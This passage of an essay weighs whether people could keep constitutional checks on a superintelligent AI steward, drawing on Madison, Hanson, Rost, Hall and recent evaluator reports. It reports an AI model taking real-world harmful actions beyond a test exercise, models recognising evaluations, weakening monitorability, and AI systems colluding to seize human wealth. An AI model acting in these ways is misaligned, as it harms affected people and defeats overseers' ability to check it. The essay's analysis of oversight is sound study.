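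Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion and hold that the weak have rights even if they cannot hurt the strong. A steward might agree and regard its subjects' property as theirs by right. That would be better for its subjects than pity, but their protection would still depend on the steward's opinion, because nobody could enforce their rights if it stopped believing in them.

### Insurance against a change of heart

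People usually write a constitution to protect themselves in case they have misjudged the present ruler, power changes him, or someone worse comes after him, rather than because they think he is wicked. A limit that holds only while the ruler wants to keep it would fail in those cases.

We can use the earlier numbers to estimate what this insurance is worth. Suppose people think there is a 95 percent chance that a steward has the motives that would give them 90 a year, and a 5 percent chance that it cares nothing for them and would give them nothing. They can expect an average of 85.5 a year. If they could remove the steward, they could get 90 from either kind. But if keeping this power reduced that by 5 a year, perhaps because their vetoes would sometimes block good decisions, they would have 85 for certain.

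Going by averages alone, people should rely on goodwill if they are more than about 94.4 percent sure of it, since 0.944 × 90 is about 85. Most people would want to be much surer, because they would lose everything if they were wrong and could not try again. Those who think counter-power would do more harm than this assumes, by delaying cures or letting wars continue, could reasonably accept a lower figure.

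The motives would also have to last. If a steward's motives had a 1 percent chance each year of changing for the worse, they would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be about 90 percent for a century but only 37 percent for a thousand years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose exact copies and mutual monitoring to make such changes much rarer. These measures would preserve bad motives equally well, so people would have to get the motives right at the start.

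### What a well-meaning ruler gets from written rules

Even if a steward's good motives were the only check on its power, a constitution would still be useful. To govern well, the steward would have to know which decisions people wanted to make for themselves, and it could learn this from a text they had agreed on. For example, people might want to choose their children's schools even if the steward would choose better ones, and it could not work this out from general kindness.

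Written rules could also make the steward's conduct predictable. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the government has promised not to build levees. Suppose each of ten families would gain 1 by building there instead of on higher ground. A levee costs 15, and without one a flood is certain to destroy 3 worth of each family's property, or 30 in all. A steward that did whatever seemed kindest at the time would build the levee once the houses were there, since 15 is less than 30. Knowing this, the families would build on the plain, for a total gain of 10 at a cost of 15.

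A steward known for always keeping its announced rules would avoid this loss. Each family would expect to gain 1 and lose 3, so it would build elsewhere. No one would have to threaten the steward, but the families would have to believe that it would let their houses wash away. If it were too kind to do that, they would have no reason to believe its announcement. The steward is predictable because it is attached to its own rules, and that attachment will sometimes conflict with its kindness.

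A written text can also help to create good motives. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for this purpose, whereas Madison wanted the US Constitution to restrain officials whatever their motives. A steward shaped by the first kind of constitution is not necessarily restrained by the second, though the shared name makes the two easy to confuse.

A constitution would therefore be of some use to a well-meaning steward and its subjects. It would also help people notice if the steward's motives later changed, because they could see the steward breaking the rules. By then, however, they might be unable to do anything about it.

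### Whether anyone can know a steward's motives

A lender to the English Crown needed to know what William III would lose by defaulting, not whether he was honest, and could learn this from the tax laws and the calendar of Parliament. People who relied on a steward's motives would need to know whether those motives were good, which is much harder to observe, and they would need to know this before giving up the power to refuse.

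Good conduct while the steward was still weak would be poor evidence of good motives, because a system that was waiting until nobody could stop it would also keep to the limits. Millidge makes the same point about ambitious people, who have good reason to look public-spirited until their power is secure.

A system could also go wrong without ever having deceived anyone or planned to betray them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes a common worry about AI systems trained by machine learning. Training might give them a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior. The same drives might lead to disaster in a more powerful system, or in situations unlike those in training. Developers could see years of good behavior before that happened.

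Developers and outside evaluators already try to judge the motives of systems much weaker than a superintelligent steward. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that severe misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what the developer intended, was very unlikely to be present throughout its models' behavior without the company knowing. Its stated limitations include the possibilities that models recognize tests more often than the company believes and that their tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

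METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the models' training or the company's safeguards. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing. Limited ability is a sound reason to worry less about a present-day model, but it could not apply to a superintelligent steward.

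A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, showed that a model's stated values may reveal little about how it will act. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of the 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

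Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models detecting that they were being tested. If training explains it, developers are learning to produce better motives, but if the models only detected the test, nobody knows how they would have behaved otherwise.

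Developers also monitor AI systems at work, often by having another AI read a system's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. The newest models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what they write when told to. In one set of tests, a recent model considered in almost every case that it might be in an evaluation of its motives.

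A system does nothing wrong by suspecting that it is being tested, and one with excellent motives might well notice a test too, but a test provides less evidence about motives when the system recognizes it. Suppose people start with a 10 percent suspicion that a system has bad motives, and that a bad system would reveal them in 5 percent of the tests it failed to recognize but in none of those it recognized. If it recognized no tests, 100 clean results would lower the suspicion to about 0.07 percent. If it recognized 96 of the 100, only the other four would provide any evidence, and the suspicion would fall only to about 8.3 percent. People would then be 91.7 percent sure that its motives were good, which is less than the 94.4 percent they needed in the insurance example.

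People would not have to judge a steward's character if they could check commitments built into its design, but even AI systems might struggle to check each other's. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, warns that systems made by current methods may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and scientists still cannot fully explain the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons. A system could also change something in the outside world before it let others inspect it. Leskelä also considers using a much more capable system as an arbitrator to verify the others' intentions. To verify the steward's intentions, the arbitrator would have to be more capable than the steward, and people would then need a reason to trust the arbitrator.

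## Whether a balance could be kept against a superintelligent steward

People who cannot verify a steward's motives have good reason to keep some power over it. They could set several AI systems to check one another, keep a veto, keep control of something the steward needs, limit the steward to a narrow job, or build outside enforcement before any AI system is strong enough to resist it. Each plan has to overcome premise 4, the forecast that a steward could defeat, or do without, every other party with power.

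### Ambition against ambition

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison explained how he expected the branches of the American government to keep each other within their limits. Each branch should have a will of its own, so the others should have as little say as possible in choosing its members and should not control their pay. Its members would also need the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Because the legislature would be the strongest branch, he wanted to divide it into houses elected in different ways and connected as little as possible.

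Designers could copy this plan with AI systems. Different developers would train the systems separately and run them on computers that the other systems did not control. One system might command the machines that inspect weapons laboratories, while another controlled those machines' power supply. If this worked, it would answer the objection that people are too weak to police a steward, because systems as capable as the steward would do it for them. In Fearon's game, if removing a ruler takes twelve citizens, nine could do it with the help of an AI system as strong as three.

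Madison's plan works only if the people meant to check power want to do so and the arrangement that gives them their own power lasts. Levinson doubts that Madison secured even the first condition, because Madison never explained why the branches would compete instead of colluding. Politicians in a democracy gain power mainly by getting things done for their voters, so a senator who agrees with the president's policies gains little by defending the Senate's powers against the president. Levinson concludes that rivalry between the branches has not protected the American separation of powers in the way Madison seems to have expected.

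AI systems with the same goals would have little reason to check each other's power. They would have more reason if their goals were very different, but then most of them could not have the goals that people intended.

Adding more systems helps only if they do not share faults. Suppose three systems must all agree before they can break the constitution, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing. All three would be willing in only 0.1 percent of cases. But developers use similar methods and train their systems on much of the same text. If there were also a 5 percent chance that these methods made every system willing, the chance that all three were willing would rise to about 5.1 percent, and adding seven more systems would lower it only to 5 percent.

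Even systems with different goals might prefer dividing the world between themselves to guarding it. Suppose two systems, A and B, each have 10 units a year while people have 80. If A and B seize the 80 and split it, each will have 50. When A proposes this, B could report it, and people might reward B with everything A has. That would give B only 20, so people would have to add 30 of their own to match A's offer. B would also be the only system left, with no rival to stop it from taking the rest. B might still refuse A's offer if it expected A to cheat it afterward, but people would then be relying on A and B to distrust each other.

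A balance among AI systems might also be short-lived. If two systems started with equal resources, and one's grew tenfold each year while the other's grew eightfold, the first would have twice as much as the second after just over three years. Weaker systems could unite against the leader, as William III and his allies did against Louis XIV, but they would have to notice its lead in time. Rivals might also agree to build a single successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, which would leave no other system to check it.

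### Whether such a balance would protect people

A lasting balance might protect only the systems strong enough to take part in it. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain on the others. This kept the peace among the three, but Poland was too weak to stop them, and by 1795 they had divided all of it.

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. He argued in 2009 that people should care less about giving future robots the right values than about sharing a good law with them. People living among much more capable robots would be like someone choosing a country to retire in, who has few skills to sell there and mostly needs the residents to respect a newcomer's savings. Hanson thought that if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, people could live comfortably on their property for a long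 time, whatever the robots wanted.

Readers objected that the robots could agree to exterminate people. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that a majority could already do this to any small group, such as retirees, but usually doesn't. He argued that organizing such an attack takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The attackers would also know that one attack makes another easier, and that any of them might be next. A group with many ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest other victims. Madison had similarly written that even strong people accept a government that also protects the weak, because they are uncertain about their own future.

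Suppose that ten AI systems each own 9 percent of the world's wealth and people own the remaining 10 percent. If the systems seize the people's share and divide it equally, each gains 1 percent of the total and then owns 10 percent. It would lose all of that if it later became the victim of another seizure. Leaving aside other losses, a system should refuse to take part if this raises its chance of becoming a victim by more than 10 percentage points. If people owned only 1 percent, each system would gain just 0.1 percent, and an increase of more than 1 point would be enough to deter it, so by this reasoning people are safer when they own less.

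The deterrent disappears if robbing humans does not make any AI system more likely to be robbed next. The line between humans and AI systems might be the clearest one in such a society, so the systems could take away humans' rights and still follow the law among themselves. Even 0.1 percent of the world's wealth would then be worth taking. Humans would also lack a protection that retirees have now, because workers oppose robbing the old partly in the expectation of growing old themselves, while no AI system expects to become human.

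Hanson's remedy is to let both groups live, work and trade under the same institutions, which would blur the line between them. He first proposed this in 1994 for "uploads", software copies of human minds, which might have human sympathies that other AI systems lacked. He noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart. But slavery in the United States lasted for generations even though slaveholders depended on enslaved people's work and often lived in the same households as them. A law can work well for the people who enforce it and still exclude others, as when white Americans upheld contracts and property rights among themselves in courts that treated enslaved people as property.

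People would be safer if at least one strong AI system had its own reasons to protect them. In 1839 five European powers guaranteed the independence and neutrality of Belgium. When Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war, partly to keep Germany from controlling the Belgian coast. Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation.

The best argument for having several systems is that people would not depend entirely on one system's motives. If each of five systems independently had an even chance of caring about people, at least one would care in about 97 percent of cases. That system might not win a war against the other four, but it could make it harder for them to rob people, which would raise the share that people could keep under Grossman's formula. However, the 97 percent figure assumes that the systems don't share the same faults.

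### Powers that people keep

People could also keep some powers for themselves, such as a veto over the steward's actions or control of a resource it needs. At best, such a power would work like Parliament's control of taxes, but it would be hard to keep effective. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be enough to protect a president from the legislature, because the president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. People who came to trust a steward's judgment might likewise stop using their veto, or no longer know enough to tell when to use it. Control of a resource becomes useless once the steward finds a substitute, or if people cannot survive the steward's response, much as the Sioux lost their bargaining power when they came to depend on government food. People would have to use their powers often enough to know that they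 still worked, and remain able to live without the steward's help while doing so.

### A steward with a narrow job

A steward that only verified arms treaties or only watched for engineered plagues would leave schools, taxes and courts to human governments. If it cared only about its job, it would have little at stake elsewhere, and under Grossman's formula people could keep nearly everything outside that job.

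*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether people could keep a superintelligent steward within its bounds. Rost imagines a superintelligence with one defined task, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions keep every other power, can suspend or replace the system, and must regularly renew its authority. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, then applies six requirements from political theory and AI safety research to this arrangement.

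| Requirement | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and judge the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and fixing it would take new political theory |
| Non-domination | Can the governed stop it from interfering with them at will? | Fails, and fixing it would take new political theory |
| Limited scope | Will it stay within its job? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
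| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Correction | Can people change it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |

Rost describes several ways a steward's narrow job could grow. Legislatures that see the steward doing well may vote to give it more work. It may exceed its powers in a crisis, and people are likely to approve afterward if it succeeds. The limits of the job may also be unclear. Preventing engineered plagues could mean supervising biology laboratories, then hospitals, then trade in laboratory equipment.

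Voters could lose most of their power this way without ever making one large transfer. If a legislature gave up 5 percent of its remaining powers every four years, it would have about 28 percent left after a century. Rost suggests making the steward's powers hard to expand by ordinary votes, writing rules for crises in advance, and having an independent body decide disputes about the limits. People would need all three safeguards, because the steward's job could grow through votes, crises, and disputes at the same time.

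The European Union already has a procedure for policing such limits. National parliaments can object to a proposed EU law if they think countries could handle the matter themselves. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to collective action, such as strikes. The European Commission rejected their objections but withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked support among member governments. The Commission could legally have kept the proposal, so the objections may have succeeded only because the proposal would have failed anyway.

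Rost compares a steward that accepts limits to a Roman dictator, whom the Senate could give full authority for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost says such arrangements worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over everyone else, was expected to step down, and faced consequences if he did not. Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

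Human institutions can often survive the failure of one check. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and eventually replace them. Rost argues that the checks on a superintelligence would fail together, because they all require people to judge whether it is doing its job well. People who could not judge that would not know what to ask it or when to replace it. Even if the constitution allowed them to overrule it, they might be unable to do so in practice.

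Rost takes most of these requirements from theories of democracy, so a ruler whose reasoning people cannot follow was likely to fail some of them. Rost acknowledges this objection and replies that human institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That is a fair defense of the tests, but the failure on non-domination follows almost directly from assuming a steward that people cannot control. The finding about scope is more informative, because human institutions expand beyond their assigned jobs in the same ways, and even a well-meaning steward could do so. Rost considers only a single system and suggests that several systems checking one another might avoid some of the failures. The narrow steward would then depend on Madison's plan.

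### Binding the developers first

People could also start by binding the companies that build powerful AI, which still have to obey courts. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall applies North and Weingast's account of England to these companies. Hall distinguishes three possible dictators: a company that becomes too powerful to regulate, a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible, and an AI system that people cannot stop.

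Hall credits Anthropic with trying to address all of these dangers in *Claude's Constitution*, but objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, an eighteenth-century king of Prussia who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no institution that could hold his successors to his values. A company's leaders can also change or come under new commercial pressure.

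Hall thinks a real constitution needs an enforcer that the company cannot fire, working under a contract that the company cannot rewrite alone. As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent an AI dictatorship. A contract would guarantee them access to safety tests, model release decisions, and internal discussions. They could delay any release for 90 days while independent reviewers examined it, and employees could also trigger a delay by petition. If a company refused to grant this power, the board could at least warn the public.

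A short delay, like Parliament's demand that William III dismiss a minister, is mild enough to use. But if a new model would earn a company $1 billion a month before rivals caught up, a 90-day delay would cost about $3 billion. The company would keep to the contract only if breaking it cost more than that, so somebody would need the power to impose a larger penalty. The delay would also have to cover the company's own use of the model, since a powerful system could do a great deal inside the company before its release.

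Hall concedes that no outside body yet has the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, that competition puts a company that slows down alone at a disadvantage, and that AI may advance faster than any institution can adapt. To deal with competition, a company could promise to accept a board with the power to halt its work, provided that OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted one too. Hall also thinks a company that bound itself credibly might gain the trust of researchers and customers, as England gained the trust of lenders.

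A company is much easier to check than a steward because it is not a sovereign, so premise 1 does not apply to it. If a company ignores the board, a court can fine it and seize its money, and its employees can refuse to work. The board would be weaker against a government, which might order the company to ignore it. The board could restrain an AI system only by having the company delay the system's release, so it could not restrain a steward that no longer needed the company. Hall therefore argues that the limits must be in place before the capability arrives. Acting early could stop people from installing a dangerous steward, but it would not preserve the board's power after they installed one.

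Governments could require outside checks by law, though in the United States they may not be free to dictate the values companies write into their AI constitutions. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that the First Amendment protects much of what these documents express. They think courts would be more likely to accept laws that require companies to publish the documents or that regulate what AI systems do. The government can also refuse to buy models whose constitutions do not meet its requirements.

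### What outside evaluators could do by late 2026

By late 2026 some companies had given outsiders part of the access Hall wanted, though not the power to delay a release. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

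Syzov (2026) reports the terms in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it could have vetoed the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

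The first results show both the value and the limits of such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but could not check much of the reasoning.

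METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar program with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that assessors needed approval to talk in depth with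 most employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Some critics think no arrangement of this kind can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. The rule against vetoes answers part of the criticism, but the evaluators still depend on access the company chose to give them.

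In Fearon's terms, evaluators can help people coordinate without making them stronger. A bank examiner can report a problem to a regulator with legal power over the bank, whereas METR can mostly tell the public. NPR reports that METR's findings about AI speeding up research at Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation, which a government would have to enforce.

### Weak enough to check

Madison wrote that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. A superintelligent steward makes this harder, because the power that would let it protect people from one another, or from other AI systems, could also let it escape human control. Weingast described the same dilemma in governments, where a state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth.

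Rost considers why a superintelligence might let people correct it or shut it down. It might want to, in which case people would be relying on its motives. It might be held by limits it could not escape, but nobody has yet shown how to build such limits. Or it might be too weak to escape, but then it would not be the superintelligence people wanted for the job.

Some useful stewards might still be weak enough to restrain. Suppose the world has ten groups of countries, each with 10 units of force, and the steward must stop up to three of them from building a forbidden weapon. With 35 units it could overpower those three, while the other seven, with 70, could overpower the steward if it broke its constitution. This works only if few groups want to break the law, many are willing to defend the constitution, and the steward does not grow stronger. If its strength doubled to 70, it would equal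 the seven groups, and if it doubled again to 140, it would be stronger than all ten together.

A steward that had to stop a hostile superintelligence might need far more than 35 units from the start. If the hostile system had 150, the steward would need more than that, while all ten groups of countries together would have only 100. People who mainly fear one another could choose a steward they could still overpower, but protection from a hostile superintelligence would require one that only other AI systems could check.
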